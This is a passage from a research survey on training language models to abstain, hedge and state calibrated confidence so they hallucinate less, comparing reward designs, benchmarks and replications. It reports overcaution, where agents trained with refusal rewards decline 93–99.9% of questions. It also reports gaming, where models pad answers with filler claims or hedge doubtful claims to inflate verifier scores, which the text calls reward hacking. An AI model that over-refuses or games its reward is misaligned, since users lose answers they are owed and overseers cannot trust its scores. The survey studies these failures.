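The 2Y term keeps a model from earning more by deliberately answering wrong. With the Brier score alone, a model that is 30% likely to be right and reports 30% confidence earns 0.79 on average, but it could earn 1 by giving a deliberately wrong answer and reporting 0%. Adding the 2Y term raises the average reward for the honest answer to 1.39 and leaves the reward for the deliberately wrong one at 1.

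In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this training raised the share of questions answered from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 98% of questions with 94% accuracy. The confidence came from a small added component that reads the model's internal state, so these results don't show that a chatbot could learn to state its confidence equally well in words.

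Search agents, which look things up over several steps before answering, have an extra incentive to give up early because refusing takes much less work. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B as a search agent with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an error and a fixed reward for refusing. With a refusal reward of only 0.05, an agent trained from scratch refused 99.9% of the time and got nothing right, even though answering should have been worthwhile whenever it had more than a 5% chance of being right.

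Their repair makes the refusal reward depend on the question. They first measure how often an agent that never learned to abstain answers each question correctly. If that share is p, with a minimum of 0.05, the basic reward for refusing is

1 − p^γ,

where γ, between 0 and 1, is a "courage" setting. With γ at 1, answering pays if p is above 50%. At 0.2, the setting that worked best, the threshold falls to about 25%. During training, the refusal reward also drops whenever the agent refuses more often than these estimates imply, and rises when it refuses less often.

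Agents that had first imitated 5,000 searches by a stronger model got the best results. The table shows averages over three sets of questions that require combining several facts.

| Refusal reward | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| Adaptive, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |

The adaptive reward avoided almost as many errors as the fixed one and kept 4.1 points more of the correct answers. Correct answers rose from 55.9% of attempted questions without a refusal reward to 66.2% with one. The fixed reward didn't cause a collapse here, so giving the agent some skill before training it to abstain seems to remove much of the danger of collapse. The adaptive version also prevented collapse when training from scratch, with 45.9% of answers correct and 24.6% refused.

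Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a drawback that is not visible in any of these averages. Models tend to know less about minority cultures and less widely spoken languages, so people who ask about them may get more refusals.

### Where leading models stand

The firm Artificial Analysis tests how well commercial models handle this choice. Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced its benchmark in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* replaced it in October 2026, dropping questions that had become too easy. Its main measure, the net score, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it uses the one-point penalty. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", defined as

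wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, including those where it abstains. For a long answer, the hallucination rate is instead the share of its claims that are unsupported.

The table combines published figures with values calculated from them, rounded to whole numbers. The 2025 rows use the original questions and the 2026 rows use v1.1.

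| | Correct | Wrong | Partial or declined | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort), 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 | 81% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | −6 | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort), 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort), 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% |
| A model that always abstains | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0% |

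A model that always abstains has a hallucination rate of zero because it never gives a wrong answer. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard. The model is too small to know many of the answers, so it must have declined most of the questions.

The rate is also hard to interpret for better models. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude Fable 5.1 both answered about 22% of questions wrongly, but their rates were 26% and 69%, because the rate counts only questions a model didn't answer correctly, and Fable had far fewer of those. The net score handles this better, although it can also favour abstaining when models know little. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question, and therefore scored zero, would have matched or beaten all the others.

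By October 2026 the best models were well above that. Gemini 4 Carbon led on net score and Claude Fable 5.1 on accuracy. Which is better depends on the penalty for an error. Fable scores higher if the penalty is less than about half the credit for a correct answer. With Kalai and colleagues' penalty of 3, Gemini would score about 45 and Fable about 2.

OpenAI's models now guess less often. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that their hallucination rate had fallen from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, while accuracy rose modestly.

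### Answers that mix known and unknown facts

These results all come from short-answer questions, which a model can either answer reliably or not. A biography usually contains some facts that the model can state reliably and others that are guesses. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* suggests counting a long answer as an error if it contains any falsehood, but concedes that considering how many it contains would be more natural. Gao and colleagues also say their three-way scoring suits long answers poorly.

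In the earlier ten-claim example, the full answer has a 1.7% chance of being entirely correct. With a 75% threshold for the whole answer, the model should decline, even though five of its claims are each at least 80% likely to be true. An answer with just those five claims would also miss the threshold, because the chance that all five are true is 65.7%.

Applying the same threshold to each claim separately keeps all five. If a true claim earns 1 point and a false one loses 3, stating these five earns an average of 4.61 − 3 × 0.39 = 3.44 points. Declining to answer earns nothing, and stating all ten claims loses an average of 1.56.

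## The case for marking confidence claim by claim

A separate threshold for each claim helps only if a model can tell how sure it is of each one. A model that can do this can state the claims it is sure of, qualify the doubtful ones and drop the worst guesses. On this view, much of the trade-off between precision and informativeness comes from treating a long answer as one block when its parts differ widely in reliability.

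The model's confidence has to be calibrated, so that about 70% of the claims marked 70% are true. It also has to separate true claims from false ones. A model that is right 60% of the time and marks every claim 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its marks don't help anyone choose between claims.

### Early training for stated confidence

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B to write paragraphs that state how likely their claims are. To make training examples, they sampled many paragraphs on the same topic and had another language model merge them into one. A claim that appeared in 90% of the samples got a confidence of about 90%.

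They then used reinforcement learning. A simulated reader sees the paragraph and a related question, and assigns probabilities to the possible answers. The reward is

log(probability the reader gives to the correct answer).

If the paragraph leads the reader to assign 80% probability to the correct answer, the reward is −0.22. If the reader assigns it only 1% because the paragraph confidently gave a different answer, the reward is −4.6. A model that can't identify the correct answer therefore does best by spreading the reader's belief over the plausible options.

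Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, simplified the output by having the model write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence. Their reward for a sentence depends on

f × log(c) + (1 − f) × log(1 − c),

where f is the sentence's accuracy according to a checker and c is the stated confidence, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This encourages honest scores, but a false sentence marked 0 earns as much as a true one marked 10. Zhang and colleagues intended this, since their aim was to flag hallucinations, and they added smaller rewards for informativeness and format. The confidence term alone gives the model no reason to prefer true sentences.

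### Paying for claims one at a time

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, combine stated confidence with a reward for being right. Their model reasons about the question, then writes a list of claims with a confidence between 0 and 1 for each. Training uses the reward

(z₁ − ε) + (z₂ − ε) + … + (z_N − ε),

where z is 1 if VeriScore supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't, and ε is a fixed charge for each claim.

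Adding a claim with probability p of being true changes the expected reward by p − ε, so the claim raises the expected reward exactly when p is greater than ε, however accurate or long the rest of the answer is. Under a precision reward, the same claim could raise the reward for a poor answer and lower it for a good one. The table applies the additive reward to the earlier ten-claim example.

| Claims stated | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.6 | ε = 0.8 |
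|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 2.11 | 1.61 | 0.61 |
| 7 | 2.41 | 1.71 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 2.11 | 1.11 | −0.89 |

A true claim adds 1 − ε to the reward and a false one subtracts ε, so the reward applies the confidence threshold of Kalai and colleagues to each claim. With ε at 0.5, the best answer keeps the first seven claims, and including the eighth doesn't change the expected reward. The main experiments set ε to 0.6, the same threshold as in the conservative reward of Kang and colleagues.

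The sum has no upper limit, however, so padding raises the reward even more than it does under precision. With ε at 0.6, each filler claim that is 99% likely to be true adds 0.39. Ten of them add 3.9, more than twice the value of the best honest answer. The model also writes its own list of claims, so it could split one safe fact into several claims.

Liu and Wang deal with padding by requiring an answer to pass a judge's relevance check before it can earn any reward. An answer gets −1 if it breaks the required format or scores too low on relevance, on whether its claims can be checked, or on whether they match the model's reasoning.

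### Where the accuracy came from

The model is first trained to imitate examples of the format, then to meet the conditions just described. Next, DPO trains its confidence on pairs of outputs that make the same claims with different confidence, preferring the output whose confidence better fits the facts. The last stage trains the model with the additive reward. When answering, the system drops every claim with a confidence below 0.8, writes the final text from the rest and prints the confidence score after each claim.

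The table shows factual precision for Llama-3.1-8B. Each stage builds on the one above it, starting with the reward for precision, detail and relevance from Chen and colleagues at Meta.

| | FactBench | LongFact | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, detail and relevance reward | 77.1% | 79.4% | 47.1% |
| Format and relevance training | 78.1% | 83.7% | 49.2% |
| Confidence training | 82.5% | 89.8% | 64.7% |
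| Additive reward | 84.4% | 90.2% | 65.9% |

Confidence training produced by far the largest gain on biographies, 15.5 points, although its pairs differ only in stated confidence. Better confidence scores probably help the 0.8 cut-off remove false claims rather than true ones. The additive reward contributed at most 1.9 points, so these results support marking confidence much more than they support this particular reward.

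The comparison with the first row is looser because the claims were collected differently. Liu and Wang took that row's figures from the Meta study, which used VeriScore to extract claims from finished answers. For their own model, they skipped extraction and scored the claims the model had listed itself.

The confidence scores are also far from reliable. Given one true and one false claim from FactBench, the trained model gives the true one a higher score about 67% of the time (chance would be 50%). On biographies the figure is 68%, slightly below the 69% that Liu and Wang got from the untrained model's word probabilities. A strict cut-off on such scores will remove many true claims along with the false ones. Even so, almost every combination of ε and cut-off that Liu and Wang tried beat both the untrained model and the Meta method on precision and recall together. Recall was worse when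 ε was 1, as expected from the formula, because even a claim the model is certain of then earns no reward.

Training confidence and accuracy together worked less well. Liu and Wang tried adding a Brier score to each claim's reward, and about 95% of the model's confidence scores ended up above 0.9. They attribute this partly to true claims coming to outnumber false ones during training, which makes high confidence usually correct. They also point out that GRPO compares whole answers that contain different claims, and differences in accuracy outweigh differences in calibration.

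The combined reward also stops the per-claim penalty ε from discouraging guesses. A claim with an honestly stated confidence of p earns 1 + p² − ε on average, which is always positive when ε is 0.6. Even a claim that is certain to be false earns 0.4 if the model gives it a confidence of 0.

### Building answers from reliable reasoning

A reasoning model can use its chain of thought to sort good material from bad. *Calibration-Aware Generation*, the method in *Only Say What You Know*, labels each reasoning step as reliable or unreliable. The final answer should then be based only on the reliable steps.

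To create training examples, the researchers run VeriScore on each reasoning step and label it reliable if the share of supported claims reaches a threshold. GPT-5 then rewrites the original answer, keeping what the reliable steps support and softening or omitting the rest. In a check of 1,000 rewritten answers, precision rose from 67.8% to 79.8%, and 96% of the answers added nothing new. The model learns to write the reasoning, the labels and the revised answer in one pass.

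Smaller models then go through distillation. The small model writes its own answers, and a larger trained model supplies its own probabilities for the next word at each step. Training moves the small model towards those probabilities, which helps correct the mistakes it actually makes.

Like ε, the threshold should depend on how much harm a false step does compared with the value of a true one. The threshold that maximised F1@K was between 0.4 and 0.5, but that metric allows more guessing than many readers would accept.

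They also retrained the main rival methods on the same models. The table gives F1@K averaged over five benchmarks.

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.6% | 65.6% | 67.5% | 55.8% | 61.5% |
| Abstention training | 37.9% | 30.2% | 44.2% | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| Precision, detail and relevance reward | 59.9% | 65.2% | 69.2% | 59.5% | 68.0% |
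| Binary RAR | 59.7% | 65.8% | 68.5% | 60.1% | 68.1% |
| Reliability labels | 63.2% | 69.1% | 73.1% | 64.4% | 71.8% |
| Labels and distillation | 66.1% | 70.6% | – | 65.1% | – |

Reliability labels ranked first on every model. Abstention training ranked last, as expected when a refusal scores zero and most of the questions have at least a partial answer. On Qwen3-4B, neither reward-based method improved on the untrained model.

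Both rewards did help Llama-3.1-8B, raising its recall from 67.7% to about 81% while its precision stayed near 63%. Binary RAR should have had the opposite effect, because it gives no credit for detail. Even more surprisingly, Binary RAR raised the precision of Qwen3-8B's biographies from about 29% to 63% in the original study, but in this rerun their precision went from 30.7% to 29.6%. The rerun evidently did not reproduce the method's main effect, so the table is weak evidence against Binary RAR.

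The evidence for the labels themselves is better. Qwen3-14B averaged 69.7% F1@K when trained on the rewritten answers without labels and 73.1% with them. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 67.8% and 71.8%. Cleaner answers therefore account for part of the gain and the labels for the rest. The labels also affect what the model writes. Switching unreliable steps to "reliable" made answers longer, and the reverse made them shorter.

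Precision on Qwen3-14B rose from 62.7% to 72.5% and recall fell only from 79.9% to 78.8%, but the answers were 61% shorter. Some of the removed text was presumably false or redundant. However, the answers may also have lost supported claims beyond K, which the capped recall measure doesn't count.

### Letting the user set the accuracy

A fixed threshold can't suit both a medical question and a brainstorming session. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, let the user request a level of accuracy along with the question. They started with biographies by Mistral-7B, had GPT-4 split them into facts, and asked Mistral whether each fact was true. They used the probability it assigned to "True" as its confidence in that fact.

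They then removed the least certain facts until the remaining text reached a target precision, and had GPT-4 join the facts back into a paragraph. Repeating this for targets from 10% to 100% produced 3,302 training examples. The table shows how often biographies of 183 new people met the target.

| Target precision | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No target in the prompt | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
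| Target in the prompt, no training | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Target in the prompt, after training | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

Training taught the model to respond to the precision target, since its average precision now rose with the target. But more than three quarters of its answers still missed the target, even when it was set at 80%. Someone who wants 80% precision would do better to ask for 100%, because at least 23.6% of the answers given at that setting also reach 80%.

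The study's trade-off curves plot precision against the number of facts in an answer, with a point for each setting. At most levels of precision, the trained model gave more facts than the untrained model with the same instruction, but Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is small. Because the count includes incorrect facts, it would be misleading on its own, but at equal precision, an answer with more facts also has more correct ones.

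The study also mixes two kinds of request. The prompt tells the model to output information it is 80% confident in, while the test checks whether 80% of the whole answer is correct. In the ten-claim example, requiring at least 80% confidence in each claim keeps five claims, while requiring an average of 80% keeps eight. One of those eight has no more than a 50% chance of being correct, but the high-confidence claims raise the average enough to include it. A user who plans to rely on a single fact needs the minimum for each claim.

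### Whether a hedge escapes the score

So far, models have mostly dropped doubtful claims. They could instead keep them with a qualification, but most claim verifiers have no good way of scoring "may have been". *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes that an extracted claim must be true whenever the source text is true. Turning "she may have been born in 1866" into "she was born in 1866" fails that test. Keeping the "may" passes, but the resulting claim is almost impossible to refute.

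The extraction instructions from Chen and colleagues at the University of Washington and Ai2 take a middle course. When a sentence says that something "may be" or "might be" so, the extractor should pull out the underlying claim if it is documented somewhere, but ignore pure speculation. If the extractor judged this perfectly, a hedged claim would be counted when true and dropped when false. The next table shows how each treatment affects the precision of the ten-claim answer when the model hedges only its weakest claim, which is 30% likely to be true.

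| Treatment of the hedged claim | Expected precision |
|---|---|
| Remove the hedge and check the claim | 71.1% |
| Skip the claim | 75.7% |
| Count it only if it is true | 76.4% |
| Keep the hedge and accept it 99% of the time | 78.0% |

Of the four ways to handle hedged claims, only removing the hedge eliminates the reward for hedging, and it does so by treating honestly hedged claims as flat assertions. Under the other three, a model gains reward by hedging whatever it is unsure of. If hedged claims count only when true, the model could reach 100% precision by hedging everything. Real extractors will raise precision less than this, because they have to predict which claims are documented before anyone searches for evidence.

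Binary RAR's check of the whole answer probably also passes hedged claims, because "may have been born in 1866" doesn't clearly contradict a document that gives 1867.

In *LoGU*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) leave hedged claims out of precision but score them separately. They turn each one into a short question for the model and count the hedge as justified if the model answers wrongly. Broad hedges, such as being unsure about someone's early life, don't count. To train the model, they rewrote false claims as admissions of uncertainty in the preferred answers and did the same to true claims in the rejected ones.

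For Llama-3-8B, precision on biographies rose from 51.9% to 71.4%, and errors fell from 20.4 to 4.8 per answer. These figures suggest that plainly stated correct claims also fell, from about 22 to 12 per answer. By a separate score, about 71% of the hedges on biographies were justified, but only 48% on LongFact, so about half of the LongFact hedges were on facts the model could have stated plainly. That is still much better than hedging at random, since only about 15% of the original model's LongFact claims were wrong.

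A more complete solution is to score a hedged claim on the confidence it expresses. Band and colleagues did this for biographies by having a language model translate phrases into probabilities, using values from a study of how people interpret them. Saying "probably" then lowers the model's reward when the claim is true and only partly reduces the penalty when it is false. This relies on the phrase having a stable meaning.

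### What readers can learn from "probably"

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models use such phrases consistently, even if they use them differently from people. They sampled several answers to each question and measured the model's confidence in a sentence by how few of the other answers contradicted it. They averaged this confidence over all sentences with the same phrase, for 13 models and 11 question sets.

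Within one set of questions, GPT-5's average confidence for a phrase differed from its confidence in individual sentences with that phrase by 11 percentage points. When Liu and Cohan applied averages from one set to another, the difference grew to 26 points. Most models ranked phrases in a similar order across tasks, but much of that agreement came from sentences with no hedge. Without those sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A reader can therefore learn something from whether these models hedge, but little from whether they choose "probably" or "possibly". None of the models had special training for this task.

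Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, argue that numbers are unclear too, since "80%" could mean the model's confidence or its actual accuracy. They would rather the model make a vaguer claim and state it plainly. Their method samples many answers to a question, starts from the most common one and gradually adds similar ones. For example, if the most common answer for the date of Brexit is 2020, it adds 2019 before 2016. A language model then writes a claim that covers the whole set, and a statistical test on questions with known answers determines how broad the set must be to reach a chosen accuracy.

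A careful person who is unsure of the details will often make a less specific claim. Someone who knows only that a battle took place in the 1640s should say so. But Jiang and colleagues deliberately use a score that doesn't penalise generality, so their result that a 7-billion-parameter model was more accurate than GPT-4o on a hard set of questions doesn't mean that the smaller model had more factual knowledge. A vague claim also leaves out the model's best guess, which a reader with time to check it might want.

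The additive reward favours vagueness for the same reason. One of Liu and Wang's example answers gives 40% confidence to the claim that police killed two demonstrators before the Haymarket riot of 1886, and 95% to the claim that they killed several. With ε at 0.6, the exact claim scores −0.20 and the vague one +0.35. The reader-based reward of Band and colleagues resists this better, because a reader who has to forecast the number learns little from "several", but only for details that someone asks about. When their models wrote biographies, a task the models hadn't been trained on, Band and colleagues attributed a surprising gain in accuracy to less precise claims. In one sample paragraph, the only claim described as "certain" is that a racing-car designer had a profound impact on Formula 1.

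Their study also provides the most direct evidence on whether people can use stated confidence. Human readers' forecasts were much better calibrated after reading the trained model's paragraphs than after reading those of a model trained only for accuracy, and their answers were at least as accurate. But the readers were told to ignore what they already knew and to give a probability for each answer, which makes a percentage in the text hard to overlook. People reading for their own purposes may treat every hedge as a reason to look the answer up, as most participants did in the trivia experiment by Zhou and colleagues.

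## Whether the reported gains hold up, and what they cost in correct content

Almost all the gains described so far come from research groups testing their own methods, each with its own model, questions and verifier. These results don't settle the disagreements over whether the gains hold up on a common test and whether a model has to leave out correct content to become more precise.

### Five methods retrained

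Amatya and colleagues ran the first independent comparison. They retrained FLAME, FactAlign, Meta's composite reward, and two methods built for short questions (KnowRL and FAITH).

Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, train reasoning models with a reward that adds up several parts. An answer earns 2 points if it is correct, 1 if the model refuses and −1 if it is wrong. The model also gains or loses a point for format, and earns the share of claims in its chain of thought that a verifier supports. If p is the chance of being right, answering earns an average of

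2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1,

which beats the 1 point for refusing only if p is above two thirds.

A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was tested on 300 questions from SimpleQA. The reported percentages work out to 234 wrong answers before training and 173 after, 61 refusals before and 122 after, and five correct answers both times. The reasoning check seems to have contributed little to the drop in wrong answers. With rewards for format and reasoning only, 81% of answers were wrong, compared with 61% when points for correct answers and refusals replaced the reasoning check.

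*FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) samples six answers to each question and sorts the question into one of four states, depending on whether any answer was correct and whether the answers agreed in meaning. It then describes this state in words in the model's prompt. Online training rewards a correct answer with 1 point and adds or subtracts up to 2 points for the state. As the formula stands, that adjustment depends only on the question, so it is the same for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal, and gives the model no reason to prefer a refusal to a wrong answer. A separately trained model then corrects the answers using Wikipedia passages.

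Amatya and colleagues first tried to reproduce each method in its original set-up.

| | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME: biography FActScore, gain over the standard recipe | +5.6 points | +2.6 points |
| FLAME: win rate over the standard recipe | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign: F1@100, gain of the released Llama-3-8B | +7.3 points | +2.7 points |
| FactAlign: F1@100, gain of a retrained Gemma-2B | +24.8 points | −2.6 points |
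| KnowRL: accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
| Composite reward: biography precision | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| FAITH: gain in precision from online training | +1.2 points | +0.3 points |

None of the five reproduced completely, but the failures mean different things.

In Amatya and colleagues' replication, FLAME kept about half of its accuracy gain, but its answers became less appealing, as measured by win rate. Lin and colleagues never released their reward models, so Amatya and colleagues had the chatbot rate the quality of its own answers. They also used a newer version of GPT-4 as the judge and trained the model only once. A weaker quality signal could explain the lower win rate, in which case FLAME's balance between accuracy and appeal depends heavily on the model that rates quality.

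FactAlign's failure is less damaging than it looks because the retrained Gemma went without the general preference data that the method depends on. Huang and Chen's released Llama-3 model did better on 190 LongFact questions, averaging 32.4 supported and 12.0 unsupported claims per answer, compared with 30.5 and 14.7 for its starting model. This is the best independent evidence that factuality training can increase supported claims while reducing unsupported ones.

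Amatya and colleagues reproduced KnowRL's score, but it rose because the model refused more questions. The released model refused 93% of 500 SimpleQA questions, up from 10% for its starting model, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. Accuracy counts only attempted questions, so it rose from 2.0% (9 of 449) to 5.7% (2 of 35). Training was also unstable, and four of their own runs ended with the model refusing at least 97% of questions. The run that avoided this used the paper's learning rate, a tenth of the one in the released code, and started with an imitation stage.

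Training with the composite reward ran for about 400 steps, roughly a tenth of the published number, and the average reward barely changed. FAITH's online training produced about a quarter of the published gain. Its model almost never refused a question, even though the method classed 17% to 56% of the questions, depending on the test set, as unknown to the model.

### The common test

Amatya and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of the five methods. They tested the resulting models on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, 817 questions from TruthfulQA (which invites common misconceptions), 495 biographies, and 253 fact-seeking instructions (Alpaca-Fact). They compared each model with the original on the same questions and corrected the significance tests for the number of comparisons.

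The table gives the results for biographies. In the last two columns, a supported claim counts only if a language model also judges it relevant to the question.

| | Supported claims | Precision | Precision, relevant claims | F1@20, relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 32.5% |
| FLAME | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 32.4% |
| FactAlign | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 32.6% |
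| KnowRL | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 29.1% |
| Composite reward | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 34.2% |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 3.6% |

Only two gains were statistically significant, both after relevance filtering. One was FAITH's higher precision, an artefact of very short answers. Its average biography shrank from 274 words to three, so most contained no supported claim. The other was a 0.017 rise in F1 with the composite reward. On Alpaca-Fact, no method was significantly better than the untrained model on any measure.

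Amatya and colleagues consider biographies a fair test of FAITH because its designers present it as a general method. But Dong and colleagues define the task as giving a short answer to a factual question, and a model trained on short answers will naturally give them. Still, FAITH also did badly on short questions, with an accuracy of 17.0% on TruthfulQA, compared with 41.6% for the untrained model. Accuracy fell to 23.1% with the composite reward and stayed within two points of the untrained model's with the other three methods.

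Accuracy on attempted questions can be misleading. On SimpleQA, FLAME raised this score from 18.1% to 21.5%, but it also declined more questions, and its share of correct answers over the whole test fell from 3.4% to 3.2%.

For every method, the final stage of training changed long-answer precision and F1 only slightly, by less than three points from the supervised stage before it, in which the model imitates example answers. Amatya and colleagues suggest that the supervised stage had already fixed the format and length of the answers.

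### How filler claims earn a reward

Some of the supported claims in these answers are filler. Amatya and colleagues prompted a model trained with the precision part of the composite reward about the garden designer Diego Suarez. The model wrote that it had no information on him, then that garden designers consider climate and soil, and listed a few famous designers. The answer scored 0.93 for precision and 0 for relevance. When the prompt was about Rangi Te Kanawa, the model output facts about the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and scored 0.67.

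As in the earlier padding example, the relevance term is too small to remove the incentive to add filler, and less accurate answers strengthen that incentive. If 12 of a biography's 28 claims are supported, roughly the average for the untrained model, ten filler claims raise the precision term by 0.15, compared with 0.06 in the earlier example. Filler therefore increases the reward most on subjects the model knows least about.

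Amatya and colleagues confirmed that the composite reward rises with the number of filler claims in a biography, which they call reward hacking. But their figures don't show that training added filler. About 36% of the composite-reward biographies contained some, at the bottom of the 36% to 46% range for methods that gave long answers. Biographies averaged about 1.1 filler claims, down from 1.4 before training. On Alpaca-Fact the number rose only slightly, from 4.0 to 4.4. The training run may have been too short for the model to learn to add filler. The falling win rates in Meta's full-length experiments are better evidence that a model eventually does.

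The other rewards also measured quality poorly. When Amatya and colleagues used FLAME's reward to score all the models that gave long answers, the untrained model's answers scored higher than FLAME's.

### How far the scores depend on the scoring

Several scoring choices changed the results more than any of the methods did, excluding FAITH's one-word answers. Counting only relevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact. Two runs of claim extraction on the same answers produced identical lists of claims less than half the time.

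Whether the composite reward's small gain is significant depends on K. Amatya and colleagues set K at 20 for biographies, the median number of claims in an earlier pool of models. Adding one more model to the pool raises the median to 23, and at K = 23 the gain is no longer significant.

Changing the evidence source has the opposite effect. When the verifier checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, the untrained model's precision fell from 35.1% to 14.0%, because Wikipedia supported only about two fifths of the claims that web pages had supported. By this measure, the model trained with the composite reward was significantly more precise than the untrained model. The finding that no method clearly helps therefore depends partly on checking claims against the web.

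Replacing GPT-4o with the open model gpt-oss-120b as the judge of short answers changed up to a third of the grades on TruthfulQA, but the composite reward and FAITH still did much worse than the rest.

To test VeriScore's automatic labels, two of the researchers independently checked whether web evidence supported 300 claims, 50 from each model, without seeing the labels. They agreed with each other on 78% of the claims, and VeriScore matched them on 84% of those. It was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

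These rates suggest that VeriScore understates any real improvement. Out of 100 claims in the untrained model's biographies, it accepts about 35, of which 34 are supported, and rejects the other 65, of which about 23 are supported. It therefore accepts only 60% of the 57 supported claims. If its error rates stay the same, a real gain of 10 points would show up as about 6. The estimate is rough because the researchers picked equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, and the rates cover only claims on which both researchers agreed.

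The relevance filter errs in the same direction. It was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so nearly half of what it removed as filler may have been relevant.

### What the common test can't rule out

Even with VeriScore's mistakes, the test could detect gains as large as the published ones. It detected a 1.7-point difference in F1, while Chen and colleagues at Meta had reported a 21-point gain in precision on biographies. The more serious doubt is whether the retrained models fairly represent the methods.

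The composite reward had only a tenth of its training steps, and every method's final stage changed only a small adapter (a set of added weights) instead of the whole model. FLAME's case is worse because Llama-3.1-8B learned from answers by Llama-2-70B, a larger and older model, instead of from its own. Each method also had only one training run, so nobody knows how much the results, including the 1.7-point gain, would vary across runs.

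But short training can't explain all of the difference between the two sets of results. At Meta, the supervised stage alone raised precision on biographies from 25.9% to 36.5% and cut supported claims from 10.3 to 8.9. When Amatya and colleagues ran this stage with the same 3,000 examples, supported claims fell by a similar proportion, from 12.0 to 10.3, but precision stayed at about 35%.

To settle whether the gains are real, researchers would need to train the same base model with each method at least three times, using the method's full published budget. For FLAME, the model being trained would write the examples. Researchers would also need a control model trained through the same stages with shuffled accuracy labels, to reveal any gains that come only from changes in format or length. People who don't know which model wrote each answer would then check random samples of accepted and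 rejected claims for support and relevance. A method works if its lead over the control is clearly larger than the variation between its own runs.

### Correct content before and after training

The second disagreement is about how much correct content answers lose as they become more precise. The table compares the main results for long answers, ordered by the proportional change in supported claims. Some figures come from dividing or multiplying published averages. The KLCF figures come from its recall score, which is capped, so the true counts may be higher.

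| Training | Test | Precision | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| KLCF checklist reward | LongFact | 76% → 78% | 26 → 43 |
| FactTune, ranked by FActScore (Llama-2) | Biographies | 70% → 90% | 12.2 → 17.1 |
| All-or-nothing score, penalty for thin answers | Biographies | 29% → 76% | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| Composite reward (precision and relevance) | Six benchmarks | 45% → 68% | 23.5 → 29.0 |
| DPO on length-matched pairs | Six benchmarks | 45% → 68% | 23.5 → 25.7 |
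| FactAlign, tested by Amatya and colleagues | LongFact | 68% → 73% | 30.5 → 32.4 |
| FLAME, compared with the standard recipe | Biographies | 42% → 48% | 24.6 → 25.9 |
| Binary RAR (Qwen3-8B) | Biographies | 29% → 63% | 8.8 → 8.6 |
| FactTune, ranked by confidence (Llama-1) | Biographies | 53% → 79% | 13.8 → 10.6 |
| Imitating the model's most precise answers | Six benchmarks | 45% → 56% | 23.5 → 17.5 |
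| Mask-DPO | Biographies | 30% → 39% | 16.8 → 12.2 |
| All-or-nothing score, penalty for thin answers | LongFact | 90% → 97% | 20.3 → 14.3 |
| LoGU | Biographies | 52% → 71% | 22 → 12 |

Binary RAR is the clearest case of selective omission, since its number of supported claims barely changed. The models in the seven rows above it made more supported claims, so they did more than delete claims. The models in the five rows below it lost correct content.

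Some of these losses are still worth accepting. Ranking by confidence removed about three errors from Llama-1's biographies for every correct fact lost, and some of the claims counted as lost under LoGU may remain in hedged form. The all-or-nothing score gave a much worse ratio of errors removed to correct facts lost on LongFact.

The same model gained correct content on biographies, where 71% of its original claims were wrong, compared with 10% on LongFact. This fits the earlier suggestion that a model with fewer false claims to cut will drop more true ones.

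A model that starts with high precision doesn't have to lose correct content, though. KLCF's starting model was already right about three quarters of the time on LongFact, and its answers still gained about 17 supported claims because it had been leaving out things it knew. In an example from Li and colleagues, the starting model's answer was vague and had gaps, while the trained model's was longer and more specific without any obvious new errors. Precision and correct content can therefore rise together as long as the model has reliable knowledge it isn't using.

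The table leaves out *Only Say What You Know*, which reports capped recall instead of a count of supported claims.

### Losses that a claim count can miss

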